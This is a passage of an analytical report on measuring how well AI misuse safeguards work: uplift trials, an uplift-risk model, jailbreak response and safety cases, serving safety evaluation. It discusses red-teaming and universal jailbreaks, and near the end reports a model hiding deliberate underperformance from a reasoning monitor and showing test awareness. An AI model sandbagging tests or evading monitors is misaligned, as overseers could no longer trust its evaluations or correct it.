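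| What the trial has to show | True success rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| The unguarded model helps | 5% without it, 10% with it | 435 |
| The safeguards reduce that help | 10% unguarded, 6% guarded | 720 |
| The guarded model adds no more than one point | 5% in both groups | 5,900 |
| The same, when it really adds half a point | 5% without it, 5.5% with it | 24,600 |

It is therefore much easier to show that safeguards have some effect than that they are sufficient. The last row is perhaps the most realistic, since few safeguards remove all help. A trial in that row needs four times as many people as one in the row above because the distance to the margin is half as large.

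Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post one of its authors wrote for METR (2026). That is about $12,400 per volunteer. At that rate, two groups of 5,900 would cost nearly $150 million. The real figure would be lower because many costs are fixed, but the organisers would still need laboratory space for 77 times as many people.

Choosing a harder task doesn't help. If only 0.5% of people could do the task without a model, a margin of one percentage point would allow the risk to triple. To limit the proportional increase to one-fifth, as before, the margin would have to be 0.1 percentage points, and the trial would need about 61,500 people per group.

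Measuring partial progress helps more, because every volunteer then contributes information, not only the few who finish. Hong and colleagues' count of intermediate steps is a good example. But someone then has to judge how much closer to an attack a person is after step six than after step four.

### Developers' own trials

Developers' trials have been far smaller. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or a version of Claude without safeguards.

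Anthropic's trials in 2026 used newer models but were not much larger. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and did significantly better than the internet group, though nobody produced a complete protocol.

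People with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, while a group in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. The older model may have been better for this task, but the earlier group also had four days instead of three to do its 16 hours of work. With ten people in each group, chance could also easily explain a gap of one failure.

Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet, and reports significant uplift. It also ran a biological exercise with five teams of three people. Groups this small can reveal only very large effects. For example, if five of the seven chemists with the model had succeeded and none of the three without it, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 12.

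Some of the exercises had no control group and relied on participants' opinions of what they could have done without the model. When Anthropic repeated its crop-protection exercise with Mythos 5.1, seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Hong and colleagues' surveys give reason to be careful with such answers. Over the eight weeks, people who had no LLM became more convinced that one would have helped, while people who had one became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any LLM.

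None of these developer trials compared similar groups using the same model with and without its safeguards. The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview cannot isolate the effect of safeguards, because the two models also differ in ability.

### The stand-in task

The choice of stand-in can change the result more than the choice of model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little biology experience on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. People with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with LLMs outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models overlapped with those Hong and colleagues used and came from the same period.

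Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing a guarded model, since 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite safeguards. This is an unfavourable sign, but it is hard to interpret because the figure is self-reported and the questions came from biology tests, so the safeguards may have correctly allowed many of them. The study also had no unguarded group for comparison, so it can't show how much help the safeguards removed.

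The trial with safeguards found a large uplift, while the trial with the classifiers off found hardly any. This is surely because the trials used different tasks, not because safeguards help attackers. The first trial used written problems, which reward knowledge, and LLMs have plenty of that. The second used laboratory work, which also requires manual skill and the ability to see that a dish of cells looks wrong. To measure the effect of safeguards, the groups with and without them have to do the same task in the same trial.

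Neither task is clearly the right one. A written plan leaves out the laboratory work, where most novices fail. Hong and colleagues' tasks included laboratory work, but they left out obtaining materials and equipment, simplified the DNA assembly and did not require volunteers to join the stages together. Some of these omissions could hide uplift, because Anthropic's red-teamers found its models strong on logistics and procurement. Others could exaggerate uplift if a real attacker would fail at a stage that the volunteers never had to attempt.

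### Who takes part, and for how long

Most volunteers are novices, partly because they are easier to recruit. Their results might carry over to trained people if it were known which group the model helps more, but Anthropic's findings conflict. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that the model helped users most in the areas they knew least about, though one suspected that people fail to notice errors outside their own field. With Mythos 5, chemists with more expertise got more out of the model. Both findings may be true, for different tasks. A developer worried about trained chemists therefore has to test trained chemists, who are not available in the thousands.

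It may be easier to recruit a broader mix of people for hacking trials. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial with 157 participants from different skill tiers, half with AI tools and half without. The trial found limited evidence of uplift, but the same caution about sample size applies, especially when researchers divide 157 people into tiers. It ran until January 2026 with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so it is weak evidence about a model like Mythos 5, which writes working browser exploits.

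Volunteers may also use a model badly. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped with troubleshooting. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, LLMs working alone often scored higher than the people using them. Real attackers would have more time to learn from such mistakes.

Time limits can distort the result in either direction. Hong and colleagues gave participants 156 hours, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and did not allow study outside the sessions. People with LLMs succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than the others. If a trial stops during those six days, a head start looks like a difference in ability. But if a model mainly helps people persist through months of failure, an eight-week trial will mostly miss that benefit.

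Models also change while a trial is being run and written up. Four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues' volunteers were working, and the paper appeared six months after they had finished. Safeguards can change just as fast. Fable 5 returned to the market on 1 July 2026, and on 7 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company adjusted it so that biology questions triggered the switch to a weaker model about 85% less often. In an eight-week trial starting on 1 July, the guarded group would have had different safeguards from the sixth week.

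### Why run them at all?

Despite these weaknesses, uplift trials can measure what people are able to do with a model's answers, whereas red-teaming counts only the answers they obtain. Tests of what a model knows have also proved a poor guide to what people can do with its help. Before the laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Experts and experienced forecasters expected LLMs to raise completion of the core sequence from 12% to 27%. The trial showed that few novices could finish it, with or without an LLM.

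The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged on a noticeably narrower range after respondents saw the trial's findings and each other's predictions. Respondents also thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. This agreement gives a developer and its critics a common starting point, though the forecasters could still be wrong.

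METR's author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers apply to each new model in between. He helped run the laboratory trial and wants more of them, so he is not a neutral judge, but the division of labour makes sense. He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, since it means accepting some extra risk until the next trial's results are available, so it would not suit a model whose weights anyone can download. He estimates that recent classifiers for the most dangerous weapons took months to build, which strengthens the case for preparing safeguards early.

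A trial also needs fewer participants when the unguarded model is truly dangerous. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a desk task without a model and 40% succeed with the unguarded one, about the ratio that Zhang and colleagues found. A developer might promise that its safeguards will remove at least four-fifths of that 30-point uplift, leaving no more than six points. If the safeguards actually remove all of it, about 310 people per group would be enough to show that the promise holds, and each participant would need days instead of weeks. A company could run such a trial between finishing a model and releasing it, with classifiers trained to block the stand-in and skilled jailbreakers helping the guarded group.

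The result would apply only to work done at a desk. For novices, it would probably overstate the risk, since LLMs have so far helped them much more on paper than in the laboratory. Trained people already have the practical skills, so help on paper may be all they need.

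## How do test results become an estimate of risk?

Uplift trials measure success rates and red-teaming measures how many hours it takes to evade the safeguards, but a risk tolerance is a probability of harm or an amount of harm per year, so the test results have to be converted. This is easy at the extremes. If evading the safeguards takes longer than the model's help saves, an attacker gains nothing by trying, and if it takes ten minutes, the safeguards hardly matter. For results in between, Clymer and colleagues propose a calculation they call an uplift model, which treats safeguards as a delay. A capable AI model shortens the work of preparing an attack, evading the safeguards lengthens it again, and the residual risk depends on how many attackers are still willing to put in the time.

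### The uplift model

The calculation has seven inputs, and only the last comes from attacking the safeguards.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
| T | Time an attacker invests, which varies from person to person | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no model | Threat experts |
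| p_pre(t) | The same with the unguarded model | Experts, using capability tests and uplift trials |
| Q | Requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unguarded model | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red-teaming |

The yearly risk without the model is

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt,

where f_T(t) is the probability density of T. The integral averages the chance of success over all the lengths of time that attackers might spend. R(post), the risk with the guarded model, has the same form, with a curve p_post(t) in place of p_none(t). The uplift is the difference:

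U = R(post) − R(none).

The paper's equation for R(none) contains p_pre, which must be a slip because the definitions require p_none. Using the equation as written would mean subtracting the risk of the unguarded model, so almost any safeguards would seem to prevent attacks that people would have carried out without AI.

The red-teaming results come in through the curve for the guarded model:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

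An attacker who makes Q requests a week needs r/Q weeks to make r requests. If evading the safeguards adds E(r) weeks, he reaches the same chance of success E(r) weeks later. For example, at five requests a week, 40 requests take eight weeks. If evading the safeguards 40 times adds 12 weeks, he reaches the same chance of success in week 20 instead of week 8.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Each year 100 people begin an attempt. The time they are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 weeks, so many give up early and a few persist for a long time. Anyone who spends enough time has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who stops sooner has none. "Enough" means 30 weeks without the model, 8 weeks with the unguarded model, and 20 weeks if evasion costs 12. The share of people who persist for at least t weeks is e^(−t/10), so the expected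 number of successes per year is

100 × 0.1 × e^(−t/10).

| Situation | Weeks needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 30 | 5% | 0.50 |
| Unguarded model | 8 | 45% | 4.49 |
| Guarded model, 12 weeks of evasion | 20 | 14% | 1.35 |

The safeguards prevent about three successes a year, but the guarded model still leads to about 0.9 more successes a year than would happen without the model. If each success did $500 million in damage, those additional successes would add about $430 million in expected damage per year.

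A developer that allowed 0.2 extra successes a year would need to reduce the total to 0.70. Solving 10 × e^(−t/10) = 0.70 gives t ≈ 26.6 weeks. Eight of those weeks are the work itself, so evading the safeguards would have to take about 18.6 weeks. This calculation derives a safeguard threshold, which none of the developers' published standards does.

An allowance of 0.2 is quite generous, because it means about an 18% chance of at least one extra catastrophe each year if successes occur at random. To meet Heron's tolerance of 1%, evasion would have to take about 21.8 weeks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a much stricter illustration, in which a system's chance of causing an event with 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year. If every success in the worked example were such an event, the guarded model could save an attacker at most about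 one second under that limit.

The unguarded model saves attackers 22 weeks, so if evading the safeguards takes 22 weeks, the uplift is zero. If evasion takes longer, the formula gives a negative number, as if the model slowed attackers down. But attackers would stop using a model that slowed them down, so a developer should count the uplift as zero rather than negative.

A universal jailbreak that attackers share changes the result far more than an extra week or two of evasion. Attackers no longer have to search for a jailbreak, so E(r) falls almost to zero and expected successes rise back towards 4.49 a year. If each attacker still spent a week learning the technique, the figure would be about 4.1.

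### Guesses about attackers

Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and say that a developer should treat its output with caution when the verdict is sensitive to details. The verdict in this example depends on how long would-be mass murderers persist, and nobody has good data on that. If they persisted for five weeks on average instead of ten, 12 weeks of evasion would leave only 0.16 extra successes, and the safeguards would pass.

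The usual remedy is to choose cautious values, which here adds little to the evasion time required. If evading the safeguards takes 20.5 weeks, extra successes stay below 0.2 for any average persistence, as long as persistence is exponentially distributed. With three times as many attempts, 21.5 weeks would be enough. As the evasion time approaches the 22 weeks that the model saves, guesses about attackers matter less and the estimate of the time saved matters more. If the unguarded model cut the work to four weeks instead of eight, an evasion time of 20.5 weeks would leave 0.37 extra successes. An uplift trial would therefore be more useful here if it recorded how much sooner people finished, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices did for growing cells.

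E(r) is a random variable, but the equation for the guarded model takes a single number, and a developer that enters the average will understate the risk. For instance, if half the attackers can evade the safeguards in two weeks and the other half need 22, the average is 12 weeks. But there would be about 1.6 extra successes a year, compared with about 0.9 if every attacker needed 12 weeks, because the faster attackers add many more successes than the slower ones subtract. The developer should calculate the risk separately for each red-teamer's result and then average the risks.

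Cautious values can also make the estimate too high. Clymer and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", since a developer that made every input pessimistic might hold back a model that was safe. They leave it to future research to find estimates that are reliable but less conservative.

### The six assumptions

The uplift model also makes six assumptions. According to Clymer and colleagues, some are false, but a developer can choose the model's inputs so that each errs on the side of caution. The table starts from the example in which evasion takes 18.6 weeks, which just meets the limit of 0.2 extra successes. It then shows what happens when one assumption at a time fails, using failures that are invented, like the example.

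| Assumption | Possible failure | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody succeeds in under two weeks | 2,000 quick tries, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance | 0.40 |
| 2. The number of attempts per year is fixed and evenly spread | The model tempts 50% more people to try | 0.55 |
| 3. Attempts are independent | A 10% chance that a universal jailbreak circulates all year | 0.58 |
| 4. The model affects risk only through the time needed | Each success does 50% more damage | Equivalent to 0.55 |
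| 5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They ask only for the most valuable answer | 0.74 |
| 6. Attackers can use only a fixed number of answers per day | Extra answers halve the eight weeks of work | 0.54 |

Two newer approaches drop the second and fourth assumptions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains nine models of cyberattacks, in which AI can change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, likewise multiply the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm per success, and let all three differ between a world with the AI model and one without it. These approaches suit online crime better, because a tool that makes attacks cheap will attract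 more attackers.

The uplift model is easy to change in the same way, by using larger values of a and D for R(post) than for R(none). The equations already allow the AI model to raise an attacker's best possible chance of success, because p_pre can level off higher than p_none. But when more people try, 22 weeks spent evading safeguards no longer removes all the uplift. With 50% more attempts and no time saved, the people the AI model encouraged to start still add 0.25 successes a year.

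The third assumption matters a great deal for the chance of a very bad year but less for the expected number of successes, because the attempts' probabilities of success can be added whether or not the attempts are independent. The extra risk in the table arises because the developer estimated each attacker's chance of success as though nobody would share a jailbreak.

Of the failed assumptions in the table, the fifth changes the estimate most. In this hypothetical case, one answer saves 11 of the 22 weeks but takes only a tenth of the total evasion time. An attacker who asks for that answer and does the rest without the model needs about 21 weeks instead of 26.6. A real attacker might get the other answers from a textbook or a competitor's model. A cautious developer would therefore calculate the fastest combination of help from the guarded model and other sources. To do this, the developer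 needs to know how much time each answer saves as well as how many answers a red-teamer obtained.

Clymer and colleagues handle the sixth assumption by setting the daily number of requests to the most an attacker could use. This is reasonable when a person reads an answer and then goes to a laboratory, but much less plausible when the model itself carries out the work. Anterola and colleagues point out that once AI runs attacks at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend on the AI's capability rather than the number of attackers. A jailbreak that worked for one afternoon could then do as much harm as one that lasted months.

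If any of these failures occurs, the figure of 18.6 weeks no longer holds, but some weaker conclusions do. For attacks that take a long time, making the safeguards harder to evade still reduces the risk, and a shared universal jailbreak still removes most of the safeguards' benefit. A developer can also compare two sets of safeguards without knowing a or D, because errors in those inputs change both results by the same proportion.

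The first assumption limits the whole method. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, and they leave fast routes to harm as an open question. Someone who needs only one answer and a few hours may cause harm before the developer notices the misuse.

### After release

An estimate made before release can go out of date quickly, once the public starts to find and share jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer therefore follows three policies:

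1. It tests the model and its safeguards before release, and does not release the model if the estimated risk exceeds the threshold.
2. It continues to test the safeguards for as long as the model is available. Red-teamers may search for months, use jailbreaks from the internet and buy them on black markets.
3. It acts before the estimated risk crosses the threshold, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access to the model.

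The black-market price of a jailbreak is itself useful information. In the example, the developer buys any jailbreak that costs less than a novice might pay, so it can patch the weakness.

For the third policy, Clymer and colleagues give the developer one month to respond. They say this figure is arbitrary and stands for however long a developer thinks it needs. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate a deployment many times. Attempts begin on random dates, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely. With their example inputs, the yearly rate of harm rises after that day, crosses the threshold after three months and then levels off. A developer that needs one month to respond would have about two months to notice the jailbreak.

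The simulation makes three assumptions of its own. The first is that once a jailbreak defeats the safeguards, the model behaves like the unguarded version. This is cautious, because many jailbreaks make answers worse. The second is that attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace. The third is that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts, or when. This is not cautious, because news of a working jailbreak could attract people who had given up or never started.

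The three months also depend heavily on the inputs. In the worked example, where evading the safeguards takes 18.6 weeks, a universal jailbreak would let everyone already at work proceed about three times as fast. If they all learned of it at once and their earlier work counted in proportion, the expected number of successes in the first month would be about 0.33, compared with 0.04 in a month without the model. A one-month delay would therefore exceed the allowance of 0.2 for the whole year.

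A developer can plan for this by keeping its ordinary risk well below the threshold. If it expected such a jailbreak once every five years, it would have to leave room for at least 0.06 extra successes a year to cover the response period.

One month seems realistic for a single known technique. Anthropic deployed a new classifier 19 days after it suspended Fable 5. But switching that model off took only hours. A developer that restricts access first and repairs the safeguards afterwards does not need to expose anyone to a month of increased risk. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their responses before release, as in a fire drill.

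### The safety case, claim by claim

A safety case combines the estimate and the policies into one argument. Buhl and colleagues list four components: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. The argument starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. Because it has to be about outcomes, a developer must show that it followed its own framework and also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

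In Clymer and colleagues' example, the objective is that the model does not raise a certain class of risks above a threshold. The argument has three main parts.

The first claim is that the model can raise these risks above the threshold only by helping novices along a particular route to harm. The evidence for this is experts' assessment of capability test results. The rest of the argument relies on this claim to leave out trained attackers, other routes and harmful actions by the model itself. If the claim is false, the model could still be dangerous even if the rest of the argument is correct.

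The second claim is that risk along that route stays below the threshold while the safeguards remain and the developer follows its policies. It breaks down into three smaller claims. The first is that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month. Clymer and colleagues start that month at different points, in their summary when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold, and in the full safety case when it identifies risk above the threshold. Under the second wording, the model could exceed the threshold for a month without the developer breaking any promise. The first wording must be intended, since it matches the third policy.

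The next is that the tests give a cautious estimate of risk one month ahead. Most of the work in the safety case goes into supporting this, with seven claims:

- The test requests represent what attackers would ask for. The evidence is expert assessment.
- The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones. Patching runs more often in the test, but experts judge that this makes no difference to a novice.
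- Red-teamers are on average more competent than novices and have comparable resources and good incentives. The evidence is how the developer hires, pays and equips them.
- The model behaves the same way in the test as in use.
- The estimated time that bans add is cautious. The evidence is the separate ban test.
- The uplift model gives a cautious estimate of current risk. Experts vouch for both its six assumptions and its inputs.
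- The simulation gives an upper bound on the risk after a sudden failure of the safeguards. Experts vouch for its assumptions too.

The fourth of these is the most out of date. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues could argue that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The signs of test awareness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5 now make this harder to argue. The rest of the argument still has some force, because a model would need a reason to help novices with this particular crime. But a developer today would have to gather the evidence again.

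The remaining part of the second claim is that the estimate, projected one month ahead, is below the threshold. This part uses the number from the uplift model.

The third main claim is that the safeguards will stay in place or improve. The evidence is the developer's policies and a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. This conclusion is probably premature, because it assumes that nobody steals the weights. The developer might also weaken the safeguards itself for commercial reasons.

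### How much confidence the claims add up to

The conclusion depends on every claim, so small doubts accumulate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a fragment of a different safety case, about cyber misuse. The fragment has only seven components, but a reader would have to be 99.3% confident in each one to be 95% confident in its conclusion.

Counted the same way, the safety case for safeguards has 11 lowest-level claims. If confidence in each is 95% and the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95^11, or about 57%. The real figure could be higher, because the same experts support many of the claims and are likely to be right or wrong about several at once. A false claim also doesn't always mean the risk is too high. For instance, if the red-teamers were slightly less competent than assumed, cautious choices elsewhere might make up for it.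 *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests supporting a claim with several different kinds of argument, so that one mistake doesn't invalidate the conclusion. For the claim about attackers' requests, a developer could check the experts' list against the prohibited requests in its own usage records.

### Objections from safety engineering

Engineers in other industries have used safety cases for decades, and some of them are unimpressed by the versions for AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that these mostly justify a finished system and treat it as safe because its developer cannot find anything wrong with it. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. In their view, a proper safety case would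 begin with development and continue until the system went out of service.

Their examples are mostly earlier papers on other AI risks. The safety case for safeguards partly addresses their criticism because its tests continue throughout deployment, but it barely covers development. Clymer and colleagues mention in an appendix that a developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, yet their example relies on safeguards added around a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. They note that how well such filtering works is an open question, and that people can undo current methods of removing knowledge from a trained model.

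Feakins and colleagues also complain that some AI safety cases attach evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. The complaint applies here wherever a claim's only support is "expert assessment". A reviewer would want to know who the experts were, what they saw and how far they disagreed. Without such detail, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can create false assurance. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

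Feakins and colleagues report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. He has a point, because a company that sets out to argue for safety may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk during development. Both sides could accept a safety case process in which outsiders write the strongest argument against release and the developer has to answer it.

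### Which numbers anyone can check

No developer appears to have published a risk estimate made with the uplift model. The closest recent attempt to quantify the risk from a real model is by Anterola and colleagues, who estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. To keep the added cost below $1 billion a year, safeguards and access limits would have to reduce attackers' effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The corresponding figure in the worked example is 5%, because the developer allows 0.2 of the four extra successes that the unguarded model would cause.

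Anterola and colleagues stress that their figures are illustrative. The dollar amounts scale with an estimate that puts all cybercrime at $500 billion a year, which could be five times too high or half the true amount. They also guessed the effect of each kind of access control. Their calculation therefore gives a target for safeguards but doesn't show whether any safeguards meet it, which red-teaming could do. Anterola and colleagues decline to give a figure for biological weapons because they find the evidence too thin. The uplift model's definitions are written for attempts to make a pathogen, so a developer using it would have to supply the kind of numbers they decline to give.

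*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defends uncertain numbers because they can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and real-world figures show no increase, its makers know they have to revise it. A prediction that harm will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This argument is good for hacking and fraud, which happen all the time, but weak for rare catastrophes. In the worked example, the model raises expected successes from 0.5 to 0.7 a year, and it would take almost 90 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting that change with a one-sided 5% test.

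Developers can check some of the inputs much sooner. If they infer from red-team results that evasion takes 18 weeks, but a real user gets everything he wants in two, their estimate of E(r) is probably too high, whether or not he ever hurts anyone. Data on real evasion are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that rapid development and deployment make it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions and to collect systematic data on how well they work.

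The data also have to describe the system people use. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested combinations of models and added safeguards on biology questions. Two combinations passed a test of whether they blocked hazardous questions more often than harmless ones, but the model provider's own blocking accounted for the whole effect of 55.3 percentage points. The added safeguards contributed nothing or made the result slightly worse. Including them in an uplift model as a separate source of delay would have overstated the protection.

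## Can evidence from today's model hold for the next one?

A developer that wants proof before the dangerous capability exists has to test a substitute for the new model. Heron's developer might put the planned classifiers around Heron's predecessor and find that 3 in 10,000 jailbreak attempts succeed, well below the 0.1% limit. But the predecessor can't complete the hacking tasks that make Heron dangerous, so nobody has seen what a successful jailbreak of Heron would produce.

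### Substitutes for the missing model

Testing the planned safeguards on the current model assumes that the next model will face similar attacks and write similar answers. The attacks will probably change, because developers and criminals can use each new model to build better automated attackers. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no material loss of robustness when OpenAI reran its old jailbreaks on Astra, but new searches found further jailbreaks that obtained help with exploits. OpenAI added mitigations for these jailbreaks and was still testing the mitigations at launch.

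If the current model is weak, testers who get past the safeguards may receive only a bad answer, which leaves it unclear whether they found a serious hole. Developers can instead pick a harmless subject the model knows well, such as beekeeping, train the safeguards to treat it as prohibited, and pay people to try to extract expert help with it. Graders can then judge how much useful help gets through. This assumes that the safeguards block help with beekeeping about as well as they would block help with virology. That may be too optimistic, since few legitimate questions resemble beekeeping questions, while ordinary medical research borders on weapons work.

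OpenAI uses a one-way version of this reasoning when it measures dangerous ability. It asks models to predict how mutations change the function of a well-studied human protein, and argues that a model that does badly at this constrained task probably can't manage open-ended biological design. The equivalent for safeguards would be a stand-in topic that is harder to guard than the real one, perhaps one restricted branch of chemistry surrounded by permitted ones.

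A developer can also retrain the current model to comply with every request, or to be better at the dangerous task. According to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI's first framework called for tests on models fine-tuned for dangerous capabilities, both with and without mitigations. Testing the planned classifiers on a fully compliant model is cautious in one respect, because the model's own refusals can't help. But the test still assumes that the next model's dangerous answers will look like the retrained model's, and training a model to comply does not make it much more capable. On the protein test, a helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. On a test about how viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42.

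Replaying old conversations is less artificial. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own staff's past use of coding agents, had Astra produce the last step of each, and counted signs of misbehaviour. The replays were fairly realistic. When another model was shown a real conversation and its replay, it mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A developer could replay past jailbreak attempts in the same way. But the records contain only what people asked of weaker models, and someone with a model that can run an attack on its own will ask for different things.

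### Which safeguards carry over

How much a developer has to test again depends on how closely each safeguard is tied to the model.

| Safeguard | What carries over | What needs measuring again |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The cost of a false or stolen identity | What criminals will pay once the model is more useful to them |
| Account bans | The time it takes to replace an account | How much harm a user can do before the ban |
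| Classifiers that read text | The miss rate on the same requests | The miss rate on new kinds of request and on the new model's replies |
| Classifiers that read internal activity | The method of building them | Their accuracy, because the developer has to retrain them |
| Refusals | The training method | The refusal rate |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The monitoring software | Whether the reasoning still reveals what the model is doing |

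An unchanged safeguard can protect less when the model improves. Bans limit how many requests a user can make per account, which matters a lot if an attack takes dozens of answers. In an OpenAI laboratory test, Astra received a goal and almost no further human input, and produced a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The browser lacked some of its normal protections, and adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. An attacker who needs only one long session gives the developer fewer chances to ban him, although 29 hours does leave time to notice.

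OpenAI reused an updated version of its older text classifiers for Astra. Its activation classifiers are probes, so it trains them separately for each model. On 22 September it also released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with "the same set of safeguards" as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, reasoning that they fell into the same capability categories. This presumably means the same designs, since some of the safeguards need retraining. OpenAI's High category is also broad enough that safeguards adequate for a model just over its threshold may not be adequate for one just short of Critical.

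### Predicting refusals from a trend

If a developer has measured several generations of models, it can try to extrapolate the trend to the next one, but the result can be badly wrong. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology, GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 11.5% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. Extrapolating from those two results would have suggested that Astra would refuse almost none, but it refused 97.3%. OpenAI credits new methods of training for robustness, and nobody could have predicted their effect from the trend under the old methods.

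The jump is partly due to how the test was made. OpenAI generated the jailbreaks with automated attackers instructed to defeat its past models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which is good evidence that Astra learned to do more than recognise its training examples. A fair comparison between generations would still need attackers tuned to each model.

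A test by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found a much smaller change. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. The improvement from Sol to Astra was therefore 17 percentage points on SecureBio's test and 92 on the other. To forecast the next model's robustness, a developer would have to decide which test to extrapolate from and explain why the training would keep working in the same way.

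### When reasoning becomes harder to read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitoring program can check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that this monitoring works less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is shorter and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline among the most important facts about the launch.

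Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning reveals. When OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed them 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, for reasoning of similar length. The effect on monitoring was clearest when OpenAI told models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra.

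AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem the models could solve without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve problems with a time rating of up to 3.6 minutes and Astra up to 30.9 minutes, though AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A monitor has less reasoning to read when a model can do more without writing it out.

OpenAI got most of these results by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and monitors that also saw the model's actions did far better on several tests. Most of the tests also concern a model that acts against its developer, not misuse by customers. Still, a developer that planned to catch misuse by reading the model's reasoning could have gathered excellent evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it no longer held one generation later. Hidden underperformance would also undermine the capability tests that are supposed to trigger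 stronger safeguards.

Here there was some warning in the trend, since the rate at which models obeyed instructions about their reasoning had already risen almost tenfold by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't yet know why it rose again. It says it won't accept further decline beyond a limit without new ways to show that the model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it doesn't say what the limit is.

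### Testing during training

Developers can rely less on evidence from the previous model if they test the new one while it is still in training. They save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and can add the planned safeguards to each one and then attack it. OpenAI's first framework required capability tests at least every time effective training compute, which is computing power adjusted for more efficient methods, doubled.

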